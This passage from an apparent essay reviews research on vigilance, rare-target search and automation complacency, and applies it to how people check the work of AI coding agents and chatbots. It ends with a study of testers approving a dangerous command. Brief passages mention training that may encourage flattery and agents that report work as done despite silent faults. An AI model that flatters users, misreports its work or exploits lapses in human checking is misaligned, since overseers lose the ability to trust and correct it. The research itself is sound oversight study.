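| Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0 | 49% | 2.0 | 5 |
| Richer machine in James and colleagues | 70% | 1.4 | 3 |
| Assistant on easy tasks | 90% | 1.1 | 2 |

A gambler could lose thirty times in a row without good reason to think the slot machine had changed, whereas a programmer using a good coding agent has reason to suspect a problem after five failures, or sooner if they are all on the same task. It should therefore be uncommon for programmers to persist through failures for as long as slot-machine players do.

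Coding agents are also much slower than gambling machines. In the faster condition of the experiment by James and colleagues, players could gamble every 7.5 seconds, or about 350 times in the 44 minutes that Fable can take over one benchmark task. A chatbot that answers in seconds is closer to that pace. However, slower responses may not protect users. On the 30% machine, players with the longer pause persisted more after the wins stopped, though that pause was only ten seconds.

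Gamblers lose money on average, while people who use a competent assistant usually gain from it. The experiments are closer to using an assistant in this respect, because their games tended to pay out more than they took in. The students in Pisklak's experiment gained about three cents per play on average, but 40% of them still left before the wins stopped, so irregular rewards evidently don't keep everyone playing, even when the odds are good.

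The comparison with gambling also depends on what people do with the reward. A gambler can spend a payout on the next spin, whereas a programmer who gets a working export can close the ticket and no longer needs to ask for it. The programmer may then start on the next bug, but people use any useful tool this way. The comparison fits better when someone builds things for the pleasure of seeing them appear. Thomas quotes the developer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months "excessively prompting" and made many tools that he hardly used.

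Using a chatbot differs from gambling because skill in wording requests matters, but people are poor judges of their own influence. Gore describes an experiment by Jenkins and Ward in which people's estimates of their control over an outcome rose with the number of successes and had no relation to their actual control. In another experiment, people who had to press telegraph keys for a reward developed elaborate patterns of pressing keys that did nothing. If a chatbot succeeds eight times in ten however the request is worded, a writer could easily come to credit a favourite opening phrase for the successes.

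Unpredictable success may not itself create this illusion. After the slot-machine game, James and colleagues asked their players to judge a fictional drug when 80% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. Players overrated the drug, but whether they had played the 30% or the 70% machine made no difference, and their judgements improved with practice.

The most serious mismatch is that the partial reinforcement extinction effect concerns what happens after successes stop, and an assistant's successes rarely stop altogether. The nearest equivalent is a single task that is beyond the assistant, where every request will fail. The experiments give some reason to expect wasted attempts on such a task, especially from users with no other way to do it. They provide much less evidence about why people use assistants heavily while those assistants are working. On that question, James and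 colleagues found more play on the machine that paid more often.

### Faulty code as a loss disguised as a win

Modern slot machines let a player bet on many lines at once. A player might stake 20 cents and get 15 back, and the machine plays its winning sounds even though the player has lost 5 cents. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. Thomas cites research showing that players' bodies react to it much as they do to a real win, and that such games are more likely to draw players into deep absorption. Gambling researchers call that state "dark flow", after the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term "flow", the absorption people feel when a task suits their skill and shows them how well they are doing.

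Thomas argues that AI-generated code has a similar effect. The agent looks busy and returns hundreds of lines, which feels like progress, but users notice the bugs and tangled structure much later. They choose among options that the assistant offers, so they feel in charge of a design they might never have chosen themselves. Thomas adds that developers misjudge their productivity, citing a METR trial in which they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

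The comparison suits silent faults in code well. If anything, they are harder to notice than a slot machine's disguised losses, because a gambler can read the credit balance after every spin, while a programmer has no running balance that includes losses from bugs that surface later. Those losses can also be larger. A gambler's disguised loss can't exceed the stake, but a corrupted customer database could cost far more than the request that caused it.

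Thomas's argument has some weak points. A physical reaction is not evidence of longer play. Pisklak and colleagues raise this objection about near misses, which also change heart rate and brain activity but don't reliably keep people at the machine. Ronacher describes only his own experience, and he combines two complaints, that some of his tools didn't work as he had expected and that he didn't use others. Finally, a 15-cent return on a 20-cent bet is always a loss, but flawed code may still be worth having, because a script with one bug that takes ten minutes to fix can save an afternoon.

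Thomas also writes that slot machines and language models are both engineered to maximize users' psychological reaction, in the models' case because training favours answers that people like. That could encourage flattery and overconfidence. The commercial incentives only partly match. A casino earns more as a player keeps losing. An AI company that charges for each request also earns money from failed attempts, but one that charges a flat monthly fee has to cover their cost.

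A programmer can also detect a failure disguised as a success. Someone who runs a good test or reads the code can find the fault before accepting it, whereas inspecting a 15-cent payout can't turn a gambler's loss into a win. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on whether people check, which the gambling experiments barely address. They measured lever pulls, button presses and bets, and no player had to verify that a payout was real.

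An animal experiment by Winstanley and colleagues, described by Pisklak and colleagues, comes closer. Rats pressed one lever to play a kind of slot machine and another to collect their winnings. Trying to collect after a loss brought a time penalty, so the rats had to judge whether they had won. The more a loss resembled a win, the more often they tried to collect. But after the food stopped, rats that had seen near misses didn't keep playing any longer than rats that hadn't. The equivalent with an AI assistant would be that users mistakenly accept convincing failures more often but don't make more requests. However, the rats only had to recognise a signal in front of them, while an overseer has to search for a fault that usually isn't there.

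## Experiments on looking for rare faults

Psychologists have studied searches for rare targets since the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators missed more and more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, Norman Mackworth then studied the problem in the laboratory with a simulated radar display. His observers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Later experiments show fairly consistently that people look less and find less when targets are rare. They provide much less evidence on whether the unpredictability of the finds matters.

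### Pressing a key to see the dial

In 1957 and 1958 the psychologist James Holland published experiments on what keeps an observer looking. Glances are hard to count, so he made each look require a key press. *A vigilance-like decrement without vigilance* (Riddick, 1969) describes how the observer sat in the dark and pressed the key to produce a brief flash of light that showed a dial. The observer had to report whenever the pointer had moved out of place. In most of the experiments the pointer stayed out of place until the observer reset it. Holland timed these deflections using the schedules that other psychologists used to give animals food.

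The key presses followed the schedule much as a pigeon's pecks do. When deflections came at fixed intervals, for example, observers pressed rarely just after finding one and more often as the next came due. Holland argued that finding a signal rewards looking, as food rewards pecking, an idea Hogan and colleagues later called the vigilance reinforcement hypothesis. But the pattern also fits the cost-benefit account, since an observer who has worked out the interval has no reason to look early.

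Only one of Holland's experiments showed detections declining during the watch. It used brief signals and Mackworth's original sequence of intervals, in which signals were at least 45 seconds apart. Riddick gave two pigeons food on the same sequence, with each reward available for only one second. The share of rewards the birds collected fell over a two-hour session, in a curve that looked like a human vigilance decrement. One bird gradually pecked less, while the other's pecks became less well timed. There were only two birds, and they may have become less hungry, but the result suggests that a schedule of rewards can produce this kind of decline in an animal that isn't monitoring anything.

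Holland's key made looking take more effort than usual. Schroeder and Holland (1968), in *Operant control of eye movements during human vigilance*, measured eye movements instead. Signal rate and time on watch affected eye movements and detections in similar ways, so how often people looked might explain much of the change in how many signals they detected. In Schroeder's *Reinforcement of eye movement with concurrent schedules* (1969), signals appeared in two places at different irregular rates, and people looked at each place roughly in proportion to how many signals appeared there.

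That match can break down when people watch several things at once. In *Control of human vigilance by concurrent schedules* (Frazier, 1969), 24 people monitored three meters for ten one-hour sessions. Half had a fixed-interval meter, a fixed-ratio meter and a meter that rewarded only widely spaced looks, and they looked at each in the pattern typical of its schedule. The other half had a meter with irregular intervals instead of the fixed-ratio one, and they tended to look at all three meters in the same way. Two further participants, who knew how the schedules worked and got early feedback on their detections, kept up different patterns over 64 sessions. A programmer whose assistant fails irregularly might similarly check every kind of change in the same way, even though some kinds need more checking, until they learn the difference from a colleague or a log of past faults.

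Comparisons of regular and irregular signals come closest to testing unpredictability itself. The National Academies cite studies from 1964 and 1974 in which people detected signals faster and more accurately when they came at regular intervals. This gives some support to the third claim of the slot-machine hypothesis, that unpredictable success makes people check less. But people may detect fewer irregular signals because they look at the wrong moments, even if they look just as often. Timing matters when a signal lasts only a second or two. It matters less for a bug, which stays in the code until someone removes it.

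### When there is less to find

Rarity has a clearer effect. In *Signal frequency and shock probability as determinants of prolonged vigilance performance*, Krasnegor (1972) put rhesus monkeys on six-hour watches and gave them shocks for missing signals. Detection held steady at 40, 20 and 10 signals an hour but declined markedly at 7 and 4. It declined similarly when the rate stayed at 10 an hour and the chance of a shock for a miss varied, so detection depended on the consequences of a miss as well as the number of signals. People overseeing AI assistants often face no consequences for weeks, or at all, after missing a silent fault.

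People watching simulated surveillance video also did worse when threats were rarer. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* reports that viewers missed about 45% of threats when two occurred in two hours, and 25% when there were 25. Most of the missed threats were obvious, such as someone brandishing a knife.

In the baggage-screening experiment described earlier, searching differed between irregular signals and no signals (*F*(1, 20) = 14.0, *p* = .001). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in a thousand experiments. However, Hogan and colleagues did not compare irregular signals with regular ones at the same rate, so their result doesn't show whether unpredictability helps or harms searching.

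Detection dogs provide the clearest demonstration of the effect, because the experimenters could reverse it. In Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues' *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I* (2023), 18 dogs learned to sniff three ports and keep their nose in any that smelled of smokeless powder. They worked in two nearly identical rooms, where the powder was at first present on 90% of trials. The researchers then cut that to 10% in one room for five days before restoring it.

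| Measure in the changed room | Powder on 90% of trials | Powder on 10% | Back to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder found when present | 94% | 47% | 95% |
| Trials that ran out of time | 2% | 53% | 2% |
| Correct alerts after sniffing the right port | 97% | 98% | 98% |

The dogs had stopped searching properly in the room where searching was rarely rewarded. They had not forgotten the smell, since they almost always gave the alert once they had sniffed the right port. They were not generally tired either, since they still found 94% of the powder in the unchanged room on the same days. The researchers never rewarded a dog for correctly finding nothing, so the experiment leaves out the satisfaction that a programmer may get from a check that finds no faults.

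A follow-up suggests that extra rewards unrelated to finding the target don't easily fix this. DeChant, Aviles Rosa and colleagues, in *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, II* (2023), gave half the dogs free food after about two-thirds of the trials in the low-powder room. Any improvement in responding was not statistically significant, and these dogs tended to make more false alerts. By analogy, paying reviewers per completed review might get more reviews done without improving the search for faults.

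I suggested earlier that programmers who learned on a faulty assistant might keep checking a better one out of habit. Several studies cited by the National Academies are consistent with this, since people who trained with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when they became rare. But the dogs had also trained with frequent targets, and 17 of the 18 fell below the training standard in their first session with rare ones. The partial reinforcement extinction effect predicts a quick collapse after training like theirs, which was close to continuous reward. Some dogs recovered over the five days, and four ended at or above the standard.

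### Rare targets in images

In visual search experiments, researchers vary the share of images that contain a target, called the target's *prevalence*. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among other objects in artificial images. The viewers missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. It worries people who run airport security and cancer screening, where targets are rare.

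Some of these misses happen because people answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that viewers responded faster when targets were rare, and that misses fell sharply when viewers could correct their last response. But in a harder search of simulated baggage, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that viewers still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their responses.

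Ghylin, Drury and colleagues analysed the performance of certified X-ray screeners who inspected bags for four hours or 1,000 images, which is the closest these experiments come to fieldwork. The screeners detected fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms in the fourth hour than in the first. After the first hour, they also stopped searching each image sooner.

### Unwilling to report, or unable to see

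Signal detection theory separates two reasons why someone might miss more targets. Each image gives the viewer some evidence that a target is present. The strength of that evidence varies, but it tends to be stronger when there is a target. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the difference between the average evidence with a target and without one, measured in units of the spread around those averages. The *criterion* is how much evidence the viewer requires before reporting a target. It can be expressed as *β*, the likelihood of evidence at that threshold when a target is present divided by its likelihood when there is none.

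For a target with prevalence *p*, the criterion that keeps average losses lowest is

*β* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss],

where each cost is measured against giving the right answer. If the two errors cost the same, the best *β* is 1 at 50% prevalence and 99 at 1%. The table applies this to a viewer with a *d′* of 3, assuming that evidence follows two normal distributions of equal spread.

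| Prevalence | Best *β* with equal costs | Misses at that *β* | False alarms at that *β* | Misses in the 2005 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 9 | 22% | 1.3% | 16% |
| 1% | 99 | 51% | 0.1% | 30% |

A viewer who only wants to minimize errors should therefore miss half of the rarest targets, and the people in the experiment missed fewer than that. The comparison is rough because a person searching an image also decides when to stop looking, but it shows that missing more of the rare targets doesn't necessarily mean that vision or effort has failed.

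The best *β* also depends heavily on how much time each kind of error wastes. In the payment example, one output in a thousand has a fault and a miss wastes 20,000 minutes. If a false alarm wastes 20 minutes of investigation, the best *β* is about 1. The programmer should then be as ready to raise a concern as someone who reviews outputs that are faulty half the time and who loses the same amount of time to either error. A programmer who adjusts only to how rare the faults are will miss far too many of them.

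False alarms help distinguish the two causes. Suppose misses rise from 7% to 30%. If the viewer above has only become more reluctant to report, false alarms fall from 7% to below 1%. If sensitivity has dropped and the viewer still makes both errors equally often, false alarms rise to 30%. In Ghylin's screeners, detections and false alarms fell together, and the analysis attributed the change to the criterion. The National Academies likewise conclude that the vigilance decrement often reflects a more cautious criterion, and that sensitivity falls mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, fast events or a heavy memory load.

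This method works poorly when there are hardly any false alarms. In *Beyond detection rate* (2025), Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a false alarm rate that starts near zero can't fall noticeably, so a change of criterion may look like a loss of sensitivity. Many classic vigilance experiments have this problem.

Viewers can also miss targets by not looking. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this possibility to 1963 work on how observers decide whether to attend to a display. Someone who looks away or daydreams for part of a watch reports no signals, real or false, during that time. Averaged results make this hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. The dogs' results were unusually clear because sensors recorded each sniff. A record of which files a reviewer opened, and for how long, could provide similar evidence about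 code review, although a reviewer may open a file without reading it.

### Why detection declines during a watch

Holland's explanation is that people look less when looking goes unrewarded. The expectancy explanation is that people learn how rare signals are and adjust what they look for and report. The resource explanation is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental capacity. A fourth explanation is that people's minds wander during a dull task.

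None of these explanations fits all the results. Faster streams of events make detection worse even when experimenters hold the proportion of signals constant. A drain on mental resources explains this better than expectancy or a lack of reward does. But in several experiments where people watched between 6 and 36 sources, detection declined little or not at all over several hours, which a simple version of the resource theory has trouble explaining. A busier display may give people less chance to daydream. People in these experiments still missed many signals throughout.

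The results of Mackworth's own attempts to prevent the decline are also hard to explain with a single cause. Klein and Feltmate recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. A break might restore a depleted resource, but a telephone call seems more likely to interrupt a daydream. Feedback might reward people for looking, correct their expectations or just make the task more interesting.

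*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports a recent eye-tracking experiment in which people supervising a task made fewer eye movements when the wait for a target was longer, but not as the session went on. This fits explanations based on fading reward, falling expectation or mind-wandering better than the idea of a mental resource that runs down steadily. However, the effect was small, and people can move their eyes without thinking about what they see.

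In their review, Klein and Feltmate don't choose among the competing explanations. They find that researchers have long disagreed about whether sensitivity declines at all, that recent work has made such declines more doubtful, and that lapses in attention could account for some of the apparent losses. They expect the eventual explanation to involve several causes. The vigilance reinforcement hypothesis is therefore a plausible part of the explanation. It is best at explaining how often people look, and much less useful for explaining why someone looking straight at a signal fails to report it.

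### From dials and X-rays to code and prose

Checking an assistant's work is in some ways more like Holland's dark-room experiment than like screening airport X-rays. A false opening date for the bridge looks exactly like a true one, so the writer learns little by rereading the paragraph. The writer has to consult another source, such as the town archive, and usually finds that the date was right. This is much like pressing a key to light Holland's dial and finding that the pointer hasn't moved, except that consulting the archive takes far longer.

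Bugs in code are harder to look for than deflections or guns. Holland's observers knew what a deflection looked like, and a screener has seen pictures of guns, but a bug can take a form the programmer has never seen. Finding it may require remembering what another file does and working out what happens when a customer exports an empty spreadsheet. The National Academies describe such heavy demand on memory as a condition under which sensitivity itself can fall. A code reviewer may therefore look less often and also notice less when looking.

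Other differences favour the programmer. Vigilance tasks often present an event every few seconds, whereas a programmer can read at any pace, take breaks and go back to an earlier line. A decline over a two-hour watch may matter little to someone who reviews one change every half hour. The chance to go back resembles Fleck and Mitroff's correctable search, but it helps only if the reviewer suspects a mistake in time. For example, someone who approves an agent's command to delete a shared file may not be able to reconsider before it runs.

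It is unclear whether the rarity of an assistant's faults should be measured by faults per hour or by the share of its work that is faulty. Suppose a programmer reviews 12 changes an hour and 20% of them are faulty. The programmer meets 2.4 faults an hour, well below the rate at which Krasnegor's monkeys began to fail, which suggests serious trouble detecting them. But the image experiments suggest only a modest loss, because viewers missed 16% of targets at a prevalence of 10%, half the programmer's fault rate. If only 2% of the changes are faulty, the programmer meets a fault about once in four hours, and both results suggest poor detection.

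In all the human experiments, participants only had to find signals, whereas a programmer who finds a fault then has extra work to do. The laboratory results may therefore overestimate how well finding faults keeps people checking in ordinary software work.

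## Experiments on people monitoring automation

People overseeing an AI assistant check a machine that does most of the work and sometimes gets it wrong, whereas people in the experiments on rare faults did all the searching themselves. The best-known experiments on monitoring such a machine date from around 1990, when cockpits and air traffic control were becoming more automated. In these experiments, people who were busy with other tasks missed many of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and far fewer when its reliability varied.

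### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the main experiment in detail. In that experiment, 24 adults simultaneously used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, moved fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and monitored four engine gauges. The computer did most of the monitoring.

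A gauge's pointer shifted away from its normal position at unpredictable moments, sixteen times in every ten-minute block. Usually the computer turned on a red warning light and corrected the problem within four seconds. When the automation failed (a "silent fault"), a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

For one group, reliability was constant. For half of these people, the computer dealt with 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%), and for the other half it dealt with 9 (56.25%). For the second group, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both groups, leaving people an average of 4.5 failures to catch per block.

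People with variable reliability caught 82% of these failures, and people with constant reliability caught 33%. With 4.5 failures per block, the variable group missed fewer than one per block and the constant group missed three. The difference was statistically significant in all twelve blocks except the first. Both groups had monitored the gauges equally well by hand during practice. They also did equally well on the other two tasks, so the variable group did not catch more failures by neglecting those tasks. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

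Success was intermittent even in the constant condition, and people still became complacent. Letting the reliability rise and fall added more uncertainty, yet it kept people watching. This counts against the idea that unpredictability as such makes people careless. It doesn't refute the third claim of the slot-machine hypothesis, though, because neither group could predict the failures.

Parasuraman and colleagues had expected this result. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that repetition strengthens this view. A system that never changes gives them no reason to revise it. A simpler explanation is that people who have seen the system perform badly for ten minutes know it may happen again, and if they can't tell when a bad period has started, they have good reason to keep checking.

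Within the constant group, people who faced seven failures per block did not do significantly better than people who faced two. This fits neither the reinforcement account nor the cost-benefit account, since both predict more checking when there is more to find, but the subgroups were small enough to hide a moderate difference. May and colleagues varied reliability more directly in 1993. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) summarises what appears to be the same experiment and reports that people caught more failures when reliability was lower but still did worse than people monitoring by hand, so it seems that no level of reliability is low enough to keep people fully alert.

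Later experiments repeated the main result. Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre of the screen to test whether people had missed failures only because the gauges were off to one side. The 12 participants still monitored poorly when reliability was constant and well when it varied. This comparison is harder to interpret than the original because the constant group had 87.5% reliability throughout, while the variable group averaged about 72% and so had more failures to find.

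In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson also replicated the difference in detection, but found no matching difference in how much the two groups said they trusted the automation. So asking programmers how much they trust their assistant won't reveal whether they are checking enough.

A coding agent that gets one change in ten wrong every week resembles the constant condition. An agent that does well on familiar code but badly during a migration may keep its user more alert, but only if the user finds out about the bad changes. In the simulation, a pointer jumped back to the centre as soon as someone caught a failure. A programmer who overlooks a bug during the migration may remember the agent as having done well that week.

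### When people have something else to do

Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. So participants could see the failures, but in the three-task experiment their attention was elsewhere. The researchers had also told people in that experiment to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. The instructions can't explain the difference between the constant- and variable-reliability groups, however, because both groups received the same ones.

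An earlier experiment found no complacency. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours and looked for pairs at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half of them had a computer aid that pointed out 22 of the 24 pairs, missing one early in the session and one near the end. The 20 students with the aid caught those two pairs 35 times out of a possible 40, and the 20 without it caught them 36 times.

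These students had no joystick or fuel tanks to distract them, and Thackray and Touchstone had told the aided group that backing up the computer was an important part of the job. The researchers suspected the students took this role seriously enough to stay alert. They also warned against generalising from two hours in a laboratory to systems that almost never fail. With only two missed pairs per person, a modest effect could have gone undetected, but not one as large as the gap between 82% and 33%.

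Incident reports from real flights also suggest that competing tasks interfere with monitoring. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents, reported between 1986 and 1992, in which the people involved had lost track of what was happening. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted them. Over-reliance on automation was a separate category. Such reports show why people thought they had missed something, which may not be the real reason.

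People who look at a system less don't necessarily trust it more. In a flight simulator study, *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust Towards Imperfect Automation* (Sato, 2020) found that people with a heavier load from competing tasks looked at the automation less and trusted it less.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that both novices and experts become complacent, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate complacency. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers were better at spotting a conflict without the aid than when the aid missed it, and those who overlooked the conflict had looked at the radar display less often.

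Temperament may also matter. Gawron describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation before doing the same kind of simulation. Students whose answers suggested they were more prone to complacency monitored the automated system worse. They were also worse at the joystick task and more easily bored, so the questionnaire may partly measure how hard people try at dull tasks.

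A programmer who writes one function while an agent writes another, or who supervises four agents at once, is in the three-task situation. Someone whose only job is to review changes is closer to the single-task situation, in which people did well. But that single task was easy, with malfunctions every minute or so and a pointer in plain view. People with no other task still had low detection rates for rare targets in baggage and surveillance video.

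### One failure in a whole session

Even when the automation was 87.5% reliable, people monitoring the gauges had two failures to catch every ten minutes. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman made the task more realistic by having the automation fail only once. About half of the people handling several tasks caught the failure.

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. During that time, the automation missed one target and raised one false alarm. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, compared with 67% for the false alarm. Participants who noticed the errors had spent longer looking at the centre feed.

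The same asymmetry appears in less reliable systems. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched several displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when the workload was high. Misses are harder to notice because the screen still looks normal, whereas a false alarm draws attention to a particular place. Most of an AI assistant's silent faults are like misses, since an agent that fails to handle an edge case normally reports that the work is done.

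In the 2023 experiment, trust fell among people who noticed the errors and rose among people who didn't. This is the clearest experimental support so far for a link between poor checking and excessive trust. Suppose 10% of an assistant's outputs contain a silent fault and the user catches a third of these faults. Judging from experience, the user will estimate the fault rate at about 3%, and by the cost-benefit rule may then decide that checking isn't worth the time.

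Still, people sometimes underestimate automation. *Type of automation failure* (2004) found that they often thought a decision aid was less reliable than it was, and that false alarms damaged their trust more than misses did. A coding agent that often raises false alarms might therefore be trusted less than one that misses bugs, even if the missed bugs do more damage.

*Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of whether predictability helps. Participants worked on simulated air traffic control, where the automation failed to resolve one conflict. The researchers told some participants to expect steady reliability and others to expect it to change, and the failure came when expected reliability was either high or low. Participants detected the failure better when they expected low reliability, even though the automation's performance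 had given them no reason to worry.

This supports the idea that telling people where faults are likely will improve their checking. A programmer who knows that the agent struggles with migrations can watch it more closely during one. But the same knowledge can make the programmer miss faults elsewhere, because people are more likely to miss a failure when they expect high reliability. Whether the overall catch rate rises depends on how many of the faults occur in the expected places.

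Bowden and colleagues' participants also came to trust the automation more over time before it failed, and they reported feeling less engaged in the task when they had it. They did not use the effort it saved to do better on their other work, so they had attention to spare. This goes against the idea that people neglect automation only when something more pressing needs doing.

### After a failure

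The *first-failure effect* is the idea that the first failure after a long run of success takes people by surprise, and that they handle later failures better. The air traffic experiment by Thackray and Touchstone seems to show this effect. Students with the aid took 28.2 seconds to find the first pair that the aid missed, compared with 14.1 seconds for students without it. For the last missed pair, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

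But the students with the aid had barely sped up. The gap closed because the students without it slowed down by almost ten seconds, probably from fatigue. The first failure might have made the aided group just alert enough to offset the same fatigue, but the results can be explained without assuming this.

The gauge experiment gives stronger evidence against the effect. By the time the researchers switched off the automation, each person in the constant group had faced at least 20 failures, and some had faced 70. They had caught about a third of these failures, so they knew from experience that the system failed, yet they kept missing most of the later ones. Surprise at a first failure can't explain those later misses.

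People may keep using a system after it fails. In experiments by Victor Riley that Gawron describes, students could choose whether to let a computer sort characters into letters and numbers while they did another task by hand. The share who used the computer did not fall after it had failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the period when it wasn't working. This behavior is closer to asking an AI assistant for help than to checking its work. Riley's students didn't use the automation compulsively, though, as only 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy.

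Trust itself does react to failures. John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant in 1992 and found that trust dropped after a fault and recovered only gradually. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) offers a way to describe such changes, based on three experiments in which 240 people classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. In its simplest form, the rule is

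new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *α* is the learning rate. With *α* at 0.1, someone who thinks an assistant is 95% reliable lowers that to 85.5% after one failure, and needs about ten successes in a row to get back to 95%.

Under this rule, the order of failures matters as well as the number. Suppose two writers each start with an estimate of 90% and then receive twenty paragraphs from a chatbot, two of them bad. The writer who gets the bad paragraphs first ends with an estimate of about 96%, while the one who gets them last ends with about 80%. The second writer will probably check the next paragraph more carefully, even though the two chatbots have identical records.

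The version that best matched the data also let the learning rate depend on how changeable the automation seemed. That might help explain the result with the gauges: people who have seen reliability change may give more weight to each new failure, while people used to a steady system dismiss it as bad luck. The ship experiments did not test this explanation. Participants in those experiments also differed widely from one another, and they had no other task. According to the paper, people with several tasks may stop updating their estimates and rely on what they already believe. A busy overseer would then learn little even from the failures they notice.

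### Does better automation mean less checking?

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from earlier experiments in which people could check the raw information before accepting an automated verdict. People checked less as the automation became more accurate. This decline appeared steeper when the automation had reported nothing wrong (a coefficient of −0.90) than when it had raised an alarm (−0.52), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Someone overseeing a coding agent is mostly in the first situation, reviewing work that comes without a warning.

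People can check less without being complacent. Schuler also had 125 people do a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them look for threats in images, and calculated the best strategy for each level of accuracy. Participants moved towards that strategy as they gained experience. In related experiments, participants gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to pay more attention to tracking. This is good evidence for the cost-benefit account, but participants got feedback on every trial, whereas few programmers learn within seconds whether the change they just approved was sound.

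The degree of automation also matters. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, from systems that only gather information to systems that decide and act. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had a lighter workload, but they were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. If this pattern holds for AI assistants, replacing a chatbot that suggests a fix with an agent that carries it out would improve routine performance but make people worse at handling failures. Researchers still disagree about whether results from inexperienced laboratory participants apply to professionals.

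### The 70% threshold

An unreliable aid can be worse than no aid. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined results from 20 studies and estimated that this happens when an aid is less than about 70% reliable. Later experiments have had roughly consistent results. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability helped people tell signals from noise, but an aid with 60% reliability did not. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) found that people with a low-reliability aid were no more accurate than people working alone.

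A calculation shows why, assuming that a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 77% of the time, the two answers are equally common, and the aid's mistakes are unrelated to the person's. The last column gives the best accuracy the person could reach by weighing the aid's advice perfectly, under the same assumptions about evidence as in the earlier calculation for rare targets.

| Aid alone | Person alone | Best combination |
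|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 78% |
| 70% | 77% | 81% |
| 85% | 77% | 88% |
| 96% | 77% | 96% |

Even someone who uses the 60% aid perfectly can gain only one percentage point from it, so a person who trusts it slightly too much will do worse than without it. A person can add almost nothing to the 96% aid, so an overseer who overrules it freely will make the results worse.

The threshold doesn't transfer directly to AI assistants. An aid that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time is no better than a coin toss, but a coding agent that produces a mergeable patch half the time may be worth using, depending on how long a failed patch takes to recognise and how much damage it does if nobody recognises it. The overseer's contribution also varies. The person in the table gives only a quick judgement, whereas a programmer can run the export and count the rows, and a writer can consult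 the town archive. Such checks can catch faults in the work of an assistant far more capable than the person using it, if the person still makes them.

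## Experiments on people checking AI assistants

People overseeing an AI assistant often approve work that contains a mistake when nothing alerts them to it. In experiments, some approve the work without looking, while others check for several minutes and still miss the mistake. Overseers do better after learning that the assistant has been wrong. It is much less clear whether the assistant's unpredictable success causes the poor checking.

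### One dangerous command

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people answer these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

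Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like a vigilance decrement. The reinforcement and cost-benefit accounts also predict it, because someone who has read fifty prompts and found nothing wrong has had no reward for reading and has good reason to think danger is rare.

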